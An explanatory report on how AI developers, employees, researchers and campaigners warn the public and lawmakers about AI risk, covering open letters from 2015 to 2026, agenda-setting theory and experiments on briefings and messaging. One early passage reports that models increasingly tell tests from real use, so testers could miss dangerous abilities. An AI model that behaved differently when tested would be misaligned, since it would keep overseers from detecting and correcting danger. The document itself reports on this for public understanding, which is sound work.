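# How AI developers and researchers warn the public and lawmakers about AI risk, and how well it works

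## Who warns about AI risk, whom they address and what they ask for

Outreach on AI risk is any effort to inform or persuade the public, lawmakers or organised groups about the harm that artificial intelligence could do. Researchers, companies and campaigners do this through open letters, broadcast interviews, briefings, testimony and expert reports. Many of the most prominent warnings come from inside the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This has contributed to a long dispute about the motives and influence of the people who give the warnings.

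Organised efforts to warn about AI risk are about a decade old. In January 2015 a group of scientists and entrepreneurs asked for more research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. By September 2026 two members of the US Congress were proposing to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks. The requests became much bolder over those years. It is harder to establish how far opinion and law changed with them, and how much of that change outreach caused.

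### What the warnings are about

The simplest risk is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to run a fraud, break into a computer network or develop a weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that governments requested after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, found well-documented cases of scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common they are. The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon.

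Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues group this with malfunctions because it can happen without anyone intending it. They also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

Another worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. A company uses its model to do AI research, the research produces a better model, and the better model does the next round faster. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers raised this danger in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A fast loop would also worsen the risks of misuse and loss of control, because people would have less time to find a problem in one model before the next arrived.

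Informed people disagree about how urgent AI risk is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sorted opinion by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the things that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. They argue that many heads of AI companies take the first seriously but dismiss the second. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the 0speed at which people and institutions change will determine how quickly the consequences follow. They prefer a broad set of defences, with most attention to resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their argument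 builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which describes AI as transformative but still "normal", like electricity and the internet.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues see rapid progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and a growing gap between those and messier tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. They still take self-improvement seriously enough to plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. Their point about obstacles seems strongest for effects that need an institution's cooperation, such as new medicines, which must pass clinical trials. It is weaker for misuse, because an attacker does not need that cooperation.

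### Senders and audiences

Companies warn about AI risk in official publications and through their executives, who give interviews, write essays and testify. They want officials to trust them, and they want any limits to apply to their competitors too, since a developer that slows down alone falls behind. Critics suspect that they also want rules that favour the companies already in the lead, and accuse them of seeking regulatory capture.

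Employees often speak for themselves. In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, not to punish or silence people who raise concerns about risk. In September 2026 several current employees endorsed the bill to ban superintelligence. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, told the Associated Press that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", and added that this was not the employer's view. Fortune published the agency's report as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Employees have inside knowledge, and their warnings gain some credibility because they could lose their jobs.

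Academics are more independent of the companies, though not completely separate from them. Over 100 experts contributed to the synthesis chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated members of its advisory panel. Industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but the writing team kept full discretion over the content. Bengio and colleagues made no policy recommendations. They said they aimed to help officials with an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

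Non-profit groups do most of the organising. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 and active in the United States and Europe, has run most of the large joint statements. The Center for AI Safety, based in San Francisco, ran the shortest and perhaps the best-known one. These groups sometimes side with AI companies and sometimes criticise them. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, a statement against a company that often warns about AI risk itself.

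People who warn about AI risk want to reach the many who will never open a technical report, while broadcasters and newspapers want a story and people their audience will recognise. Famous signatories help with both. When the Duke of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed the same text in 2025, Fox, CBS and CNBC all covered it, according to Future of Life Institute.

Lawmakers want expertise that their own offices lack, and they want allies. Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a briefing by AI experts for fellow senators on 16 September 2026 and, a week later, unveiled the superintelligence bill with Representative Greg Casar. Sanders used the industry's warnings to argue for stricter measures than many in the industry wanted. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that if company leaders "acknowledge they are losing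 control", it would be irresponsible to let them go on. Casar acknowledged that some in the industry opposed a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Other politicians hear the same warnings but reject the proposed restrictions. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that AI was a race with China, and repeated his objection to any "globalist scheme to control" it.

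Civil society groups, the organised groups outside government and business, used to be an audience for warnings about AI and now issue warnings themselves. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, alongside AI campaign groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI. Such an alliance gives the specialist groups members, local branches and political reach, and it gives unions and churches technical backing for concerns they already had about work, children or human dignity. The allies do not always want the same law. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach" than a ban.

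### Joint statements from 2015 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute drafted the 2015 letter, circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico and published it on 12 January. More than 150 people signed at first, among them the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind. They asked for research on how to make AI systems reliable, secure and controllable, and attached a twelve-page list of priorities. Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the institute, hoped for wording that people who feared superintelligence and people who thought press coverage alarmist could both sign. The signatories did not ask for legislation, and none followed, but Musk gave the institute $10 million, which helped to pay for 37 research projects that year.

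Two years later the institute gathered more than 100 researchers and thinkers at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles for conducting AI research and handling its long-term risks. About 1,800 AI and robotics researchers and 3,900 other people signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. The California legislature endorsed them in a nonbinding resolution in 2018. By 2023 the institute itself judged that the principles had not governed behaviour. One principle called for planning for advanced AI with care in proportion to its importance, and the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) says that this planning "is not happening".

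The pause letter of March 2023 appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They also wanted new regulators, independent audits, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm. The request did not extend to AI research in general or to products already on sale, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later passed 30,000.

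Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, and others thought the letter was sensational and distracted from present harms such as biased algorithms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. No industry-wide pause took place. A year later, one of the institute's founders conceded in a review, *The Pause Letter*, that the companies had, if anything, sped up (Aguirre, 2024).

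In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that made no demand a signatory might dispute. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hassabis, Altman, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories; the last two are winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, also signed. According to Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts worried about it. The statement did well on those terms. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". But the statement committed nobody to a particular measure,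 so a company could sign it and change nothing, and critics noted that some signatories went on financing the work they called dangerous.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at launch, and the institute's count has since passed 134,000. The coalition was wider than any before it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, named evangelical leaders, a papal adviser, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and five Nobel laureates, but no head of a frontier developer. The stronger demand drew broader public support but seems to have lost the executives who had signed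 the one-sentence statement of 2023.

The institute released a US poll at the same time, in which 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark presented the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people who don't support the status quo may want many different things or have no opinion. The 64% figure is a closer measure of how many Americans oppose a race.

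The Sanders–Casar bill came eleven months later and is similar to the 2025 demand but stricter. Fortune reported that it would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and allow prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases. The similarity does not show that the statement led to the bill.

### From exposure to a binding rule

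Disputes about whether outreach "works" often come from confusing different kinds of success. A warning can succeed in one way and fail in another, so it helps to separate six steps.

| Step | What happens | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The message reaches a person | Audience figures, attendance at a briefing |
| Attention | The person or institution gives the subject time | News coverage, questions to officials |
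| Belief | The person's view of the risk changes | Survey answers with and without the message |
| Stated position | The person takes a side in public | A speech, a signature, a campaign promise |
| Official action | A public body does something | A hearing, a bill, an executive order |
| Binding rule | The law compels developers to act | A rule in force, with penalties |

The pause letter drew wide attention but did not bring about the halt in training that its signatories requested. Six months after it appeared, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that the main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and that an immediate pause had never seemed likely. By that standard, Tegmark was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter", since newspapers covered it, the Senate held hearings, and politicians grew comfortable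 asking about the subject.

Not everyone goes through the steps in order, either. A legislator may vote for a bill without believing any of the warnings, in exchange for a colleague's support on something else. Others may be convinced but do nothing because their voters care more about prices.

### How a subject reaches the government's agenda

Political scientists have studied the passage from attention to law for half a century, and three of their ideas bear directly on AI.

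Agenda-setting is the process by which a subject comes to be seen as one that government must deal with. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential campaign, and compared the answers with the space that the news media gave each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.97. On this account, the media influence which subjects people think about more than what people conclude about them. The correlation doesn't show whether the media influenced voters or voters influenced the media, but the distinction is useful because a letter may put AI on the front page without changing readers' opinions of it.

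John Kingdon studied the next stage in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport. He found that three things develop largely independently: officials come to recognise a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood or the party in power changes. When all three coincide, there is a short "policy window" in which a rule can pass, and people with a proposal ready may succeed after years of failure. The bill to ban superintelligence addressed a problem that many politicians acknowledged, and it had a detailed text. In September 2026 it lacked favourable political conditions, since Republicans controlled Congress and the president opposed such restrictions.

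Policy windows often open after a focusing event, which Thomas Birkland defined in *After Disaster* (1997) as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or points to greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Campaigners on AI draw analogies to such events. Sanders cited Chernobyl, and Aguirre cited the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which Aguirre said nearly shut down the American nuclear industry. The release of an impressive new model also draws attention, but it fits Birkland's definition only if people see harm in it. This distinction matters for judging outreach, because a warning that comes just before an accident may look far more persuasive than it was.

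### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute wrote in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". But ChatGPT had introduced millions of people to the technology four months before the letter, and GPT-4 had just come out. Campaigners tend to speak when interest is already rising, so some of the attention that follows a letter would have come anyway.

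It is also unclear how much the letter affected laws and agreements. Aguirre listed three developments in the year after it: President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the European Parliament's approval of the EU AI Act. The European Commission had already proposed that act in April 2021, so the letter could at most have affected its later contents or how quickly it passed. The letter is more likely to have influenced the executive order, but the order had many other supporters, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The letter may still have had some effect even though the companies did not pause, since governments might have done less without it.

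Researchers can partly solve this problem with experiments, in which they randomly choose who receives a message and use the people who don't receive it as the comparison that historical cases lack. Experiments suit the early steps, attention and belief, much better than the last ones, because nobody can randomly assign parliaments to pass a law. For a single campaign, researchers usually use process tracing instead, which means checking whether each step in a proposed causal chain left evidence. For example, Sunak's reply to the extinction statement shows that the message reached the head of a government, which announced the following month that it would host the Bletchley summit. The reply does not show whether he would have held the summit without the statement.

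## Experiments that sent lawmakers information about AI

A field experiment is a randomised experiment on people going about their normal work. In a legislature, researchers might randomly choose which members receive a fact sheet by email and which receive a plain introduction, then count what each group does next.

The lottery matters because campaigners otherwise choose whom to approach and lawmakers choose whom to meet. ControlAI briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. If some of them later speak about AI, the briefing may have persuaded them, or they may have accepted the meeting because they already cared, and a record of meetings cannot show which. A lottery makes the groups alike on average in party, seniority, prior interest and every other trait, measured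 or not. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference.

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist who worked as an unpaid intern in a southern US state legislature, faced this problem when using the legislature's own records. The median member of the lower house cosponsored (publicly signed on to support) 12.5% of veterans' bills before the legislature closed its joint committee on veterans' affairs, and 4.7% in the next assembly (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*). Perhaps members had lost a source of information and no longer felt sure enough to take a position. But the political context or the legislative agenda might also have changed, and Zelizer concluded that only an experiment could settle the question.

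### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran a field experiment on AI policy in late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

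The email had six versions, which combined three kinds of content with two frames. Some offices received a story, others received expert information (neutral facts with fact sheets attached), and the control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. One frame stressed economic and technological competition, and the other stressed ethical and social implications. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), a later article for the London School of Economics, gives two examples of the stories: the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

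Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether an office clicked on the material, clicked to register for a webinar on AI for state legislators, or attended the webinar that December. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The result supports the claim that stories do no worse than expert information, which is surprising for so technical a subject, but not the claim that they do better.

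Both figures are relative gains, so their practical size depends on how many offices would have responded to the control email. Suppose that 50 offices in every 1,000 did. This rate is an assumption to make the arithmetic concrete. Expert information would then engage 50 × 1.28 = 64 offices and a story 50 × 1.34 = 67, which is 14 and 17 more than the control. The extra offices rise in proportion to the assumed rate:

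| Assumed response to the control email, per 1,000 offices | Extra offices with expert information | Extra offices with a story |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 6 | about 7 |
| 50 | 14 | 17 |
| 100 | 28 | 34 |

Even in the last row, 866 of every 1,000 offices would ignore the story. That may still be a good return, since an email costs almost nothing to send. The comparison is also fairly demanding. Because the control group heard from the same organisation, the gains come from what the email contained rather than from contact itself.

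Legislators of both parties engaged as readily with messages framed around ethical harms as with those framed around economic competition. This is weak evidence about how they would respond to warnings of extinction or loss of control. A harm such as a wrongful arrest has already happened to a named person, and a legislator can understand it without a theory of future AI.

Some legislatures responded much more than others. Offices engaged more in legislatures with full-time staff and long sessions than in those that meet for as little as a month a year, and more in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Schiff and Schiff saw a dilemma, since the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most but are harder to reach. These patterns are weaker evidence than the main result because the lottery did not decide which states had large staffs or AI laws, and well-staffed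 offices may simply have had more time to read the email.

A click is a sign of attention, one of the stages between exposure to information and a binding rule. Clicking takes little effort, a lawmaker's assistant may do it, and an office can open a fact sheet to argue against it. Schiff and Schiff did not measure whether recipients changed their views, sponsored a bill or voted differently.

The results may also not apply today, because the experiment took place in 2021. States considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithmic tools between 2019 and 2022 (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026, *How New Issues Become Polarized*), but many legislators had not yet dealt with the subject. If inexperience made offices curious then, the same email might have less effect in 2026, when lawmakers have heard a great deal about AI and some have taken sides. But far more of them now have a reason to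 open it.

### Whether officials believe experts

*Do Policymakers Listen To Experts?* (Lee, 2021) tested whether information changes officials' minds, using a survey experiment with 690 state and local policymakers across the United States. The officials read a short neutral description of each of three policy disputes. Some of them, chosen at random, also read a sentence reporting what experts at several universities had concluded after examining the issue. The experts had concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified food is safe to eat, and that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing.

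Lee picked these issues because the findings conflict with views common in different parties. Republicans tend to oppose needle exchanges, and Democrats tend to favour rent control. After reading, the officials estimated how many experts held the stated view and gave their own position on a seven-point scale.

The extra sentence moved both answers towards the experts. On scales converted to run from 0 to 1, officials' estimates of expert agreement rose by 0.08 to 0.14. Their own policy positions moved by 0.09 on rent control and 0.08 on genetically modified food, or about half a step on the seven-point scale. The shift on needle exchanges was 0.04, too small to distinguish from chance. Officials changed their view of what experts think somewhat more than their view of what government should do, at least on two of the three issues.

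Lee then showed the sentence to the control group and asked them again. Those who had opposed the experts' position moved about as far as those who had been undecided, and slightly further on rent control. This counts against the common suspicion that politicians accept evidence only when it suits them. But people who already agreed with the experts had little room to move, and Lee acknowledged that this could hide a partisan bias.

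The sample also leaned urban and liberal. Donald Trump had won 39% of the 2016 vote in the sample's median state legislative district, compared with 51% in the median district nationally. Officials answered within minutes of reading the sentence, so the survey didn't measure how long the change lasted. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran the published code and obtained nearly identical results. This checks Lee's calculations, but repeating the survey with new officials would be a stronger test.

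These results are also difficult to apply to AI because Lee could honestly tell officials that experts had reached a conclusion. Researchers agree on parts of AI risk, for instance that criminals already use AI for scams, but they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what governments should do about it. A lawmaker may hear opposing views from Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, whereas Lee's respondents heard one side and had no reason to think that other experts dissented.

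Some newer survey experiments concern AI, though they answer slightly different questions. In *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias randomly assigned 1,310 people in the European Union and the United States to read about disinformation, job losses or online child safety. Reading about disinformation or child safety affected conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than liberals', although liberals were more supportive of regulation overall. But the participants included lobbyists, academics and members of the public as well as policymakers and their advisers, so the result may not hold for lawmakers alone. *Elite-Public Perceptual Dynamics on AI Governance* describes a conjoint experiment that compared the views of public servants and citizens in South Korea. In a conjoint experiment, people judge hypothetical policies whose features vary at random, so that researchers can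 work out which features matter to them. This is useful to anyone drafting a bill, but it measures existing preferences, not the effect of a warning.

### Briefings and public support for a bill

Zelizer's experiment went further than a survey because it measured what legislators did on the public record. In 2015 Zelizer met 76 members of the lower house one at a time on behalf of the legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus. The study included 16 veterans' bills, and a lottery picked four for each member's briefing. The member received a one-page report on each bill, covering the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. One bill concerned a state scholarship that students training as military officers were losing early because their extra courses counted towards a cap on credits.

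This design compares each legislator with themselves. A member who signs bills readily will do so for both the four briefed bills and the other twelve, so that habit can't explain a difference between the two groups. The design also produces a lot of data from a small chamber, with 304 pairings of a member and a briefed bill and 912 of a member and an unbriefed one. All 76 members agreed to meet, and Zelizer briefed 74 of them in person, one by phone and one through an assistant.

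Members cosponsored 8.1% of the bills they had no briefing on and 13.5% of the bills they had a briefing on. That is a gain of 5.4 percentage points, or more than 60% from a low starting rate. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimated the gain at 5.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.4.

In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer translated this into one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill, and called the effect "relatively modest". Each meeting covered four bills in about 15 minutes, so this is roughly one extra cosponsor for every five meetings. The briefings also had some effect on legislators who shared an office with a briefed colleague. Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 to study this, and estimated that the effect on officemates was about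 60% as large as that of a direct briefing. The earlier estimate in the dissertation was nearly 80%.

One bill contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings on it were critical. Among members who received no briefing on the bill, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it after its sponsor had corrected the error. Briefed members were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This is only one bill, and the evidence that the drop in cosponsorship was not due to chance is weak. Still, the result suggests that members were responding to the content of the briefings, not just returning a favour to an intern.

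Zelizer found that briefings worked best on members who were already inclined to support a bill and did little to win over the rest. Lee, by contrast, found that opponents moved as much as the undecided. The most likely explanation is that an official can shift slightly on an anonymous questionnaire without consequences, while a cosponsor has to defend the decision to voters and colleagues.

Veterans' bills are also much easier to support than most AI bills. Only one of the six that reached the floor drew any votes against it. Zelizer chose the subject partly for ethical reasons, because an experiment that changes a contested law could harm people who never agreed to take part. He got party leaders' approval and kept to issues with broad support in both parties. A researcher who followed the same rule could brief legislators on a popular bill against AI scams, but could hardly brief them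 on a ban on superintelligence. The bills on which evidence would be most valuable are therefore among the hardest to study this way. Zelizer also expected officemates to have less influence on prominent, contested issues, where legislators already know more.

Information can sometimes lead officials to act. *How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, describes an experiment with Brazilian municipalities. The researchers worked with a nonpartisan association of local governments to invite officials to a session on research findings, including evidence that reminder letters encourage people to pay their taxes. Officials left with a printed summary. Those who attended were 33% more likely to have introduced such letters 15 to 24 months later, according to Columbia Business School's *Making academic research accessible can lead significant policy*. But a Brazilian mayor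 has considerable personal power over local policy, while a legislator persuaded by a briefing on AI still needs a majority to pass a law. Reminder letters are also cheap and have no organised opponents.

### Who sends the information

Zelizer briefed lawmakers as part of the legislature's staff. Most people who warn lawmakers about AI come from outside, and many have a stake in the outcome. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested how much these differences matter in four experiments with real lobbyists.

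For one of these studies, the researchers returned to the same southern legislature in 2016, again with 16 veterans' bills. They randomly assigned members to hear about four of the bills from a legislative staffer, to hear the same information from a citizen advocate, or to receive no briefing. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the members. Cosponsorship was 16.3% with no briefing, 13.5% with the advocate and 26.7% with the staffer.

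Much of this large gap arose by chance, because the lottery gave the staffer a disproportionate share of two popular bills. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated that the staffer raised support by 4.0 points (standard error 3.1) and that the advocate lowered it by 1.2 points (standard error 2.1). Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The case for the staffer's advantage therefore depends heavily on the previous year's experiment, in which a similar briefing had a clear effect. Camp and colleagues think nonpartisan staff are more credible than outside advocates, which is plausible, but this comparison alone is too imprecise to establish it.

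The other three experiments took place in a northern state between 2016 and 2018, and are more like Schiff and Schiff's because the information went out by email. In 2016 and again in 2017, a college's lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators to tweet their support for two education programmes, and sent each of them research on only one of the two, chosen at random. In 2016, legislators tweeted for the programme they had research on in 1.4% of cases and for the other programme in 2.9%. In 2017, the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%. In 2018, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed 96 legislators about student aid and did not contact a control group of 100. Nobody in either group tweeted. Some legislators and staff replied to the emails, so at least some had read them. A tweet is an unusual thing to ask for, and with so few tweets the experiments could easily have missed a small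 effect. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an email which gets legislators' attention will also get their public support.

The sender in Schiff and Schiff's experiment, a think tank, falls somewhere between a staffer and a lobbyist. It was outside the legislature, but it was nonpartisan and was offering a webinar, not promoting a bill. An AI company has much more at stake. Lawmakers may discount its warnings as an attempt to shape rules in its own favour, as critics of the industry do. They may also find a company unusually believable when it describes the dangers of its own product, since it appears to be speaking against its interest. None of these experiments used an AI company as the sender, so they don't show which reaction is stronger. The most direct test would be to send the same page of information to randomly chosen offices under the names of a company, a think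 tank and the legislature's own research staff, and to track which bills those offices then supported.

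## Experiments on what persuades the public

Members of the public are easier to experiment on than lawmakers because there are far more of them and many will answer an online survey for a small fee. In survey experiments on AI risk, researchers also randomly assign people to read different messages, or no message, and compare the groups' average answers to the same questions.

Studies without random assignment can report dramatic results. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which people spent about three minutes reading about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But they were judging for themselves whether their views had changed, and could easily guess which answer the author hoped for. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared people's answers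 before and after an event at Harvard. This is better than asking people whether they changed their minds, but people who choose to attend such an event are not typical of the public.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Critics often object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the objection is true of individuals, people who have just read about extinction should take bias, misinformation and job losses less seriously than people who have not.

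*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short opening texts about existential risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep tone and political slant the same across groups.

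Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

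| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
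| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently make immediate harms seem less serious. The best evidence that they distract from immediate harms comes from Study 2, where ratings of those harms fell by 0.42 points, just missing significance. Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, found a small rise. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely.

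Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that debate about distant dangers does not automatically crowd out concern about current ones.

The objection can still be true of institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited hearings and a research funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments don't show whether existential warnings affect funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Budgets and committee agendas would be better evidence on that than surveys. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

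Hoes and Gilardi's main results are also limited to how people rate risks. They asked some participants about AI policies and a petition, but their article concentrates on the ratings, so it does not establish whether greater concern led to greater support for regulation.

### Which dangers move people to act

Campaigners want to know which danger would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four randomly chosen messages was the most compelling and which was the least.

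Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the closest theme to national security, did moderately well and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show whether any of them changes minds. A message that ranks last may still raise concern, as the existential headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. People may also misjudge what would make them act. In focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

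Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI. They also favour building a public movement around everyday harms, which is a reason to look for confirmation from other sources.

Some of the evidence comes from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements. It wrote in *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, a funding proposal for message experiments on the site Manifund, that "virtually no empirical research exists" on mobilising people around AI governance. Its randomised trial of March 2026 measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first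 sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

These scores are not percentages of people, and a score of 14 does not show whether reading about extinction worked better than reading nothing. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is stronger evidence than a stated intention. But that figure covers the whole sample, so it does not show which harm led people to sign.

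Extinction came last in both the American and British tests, which used different methods. The evidence for jobs is less consistent. Jobs came first in the American test, but that test did not include the environment, which beat jobs by a wide margin in the British one.

A campaign about jobs or data centres might therefore attract more supporters than one about extinction, but those supporters may want a different law. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigning on everyday harms will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They accept that such a campaign could achieve only shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

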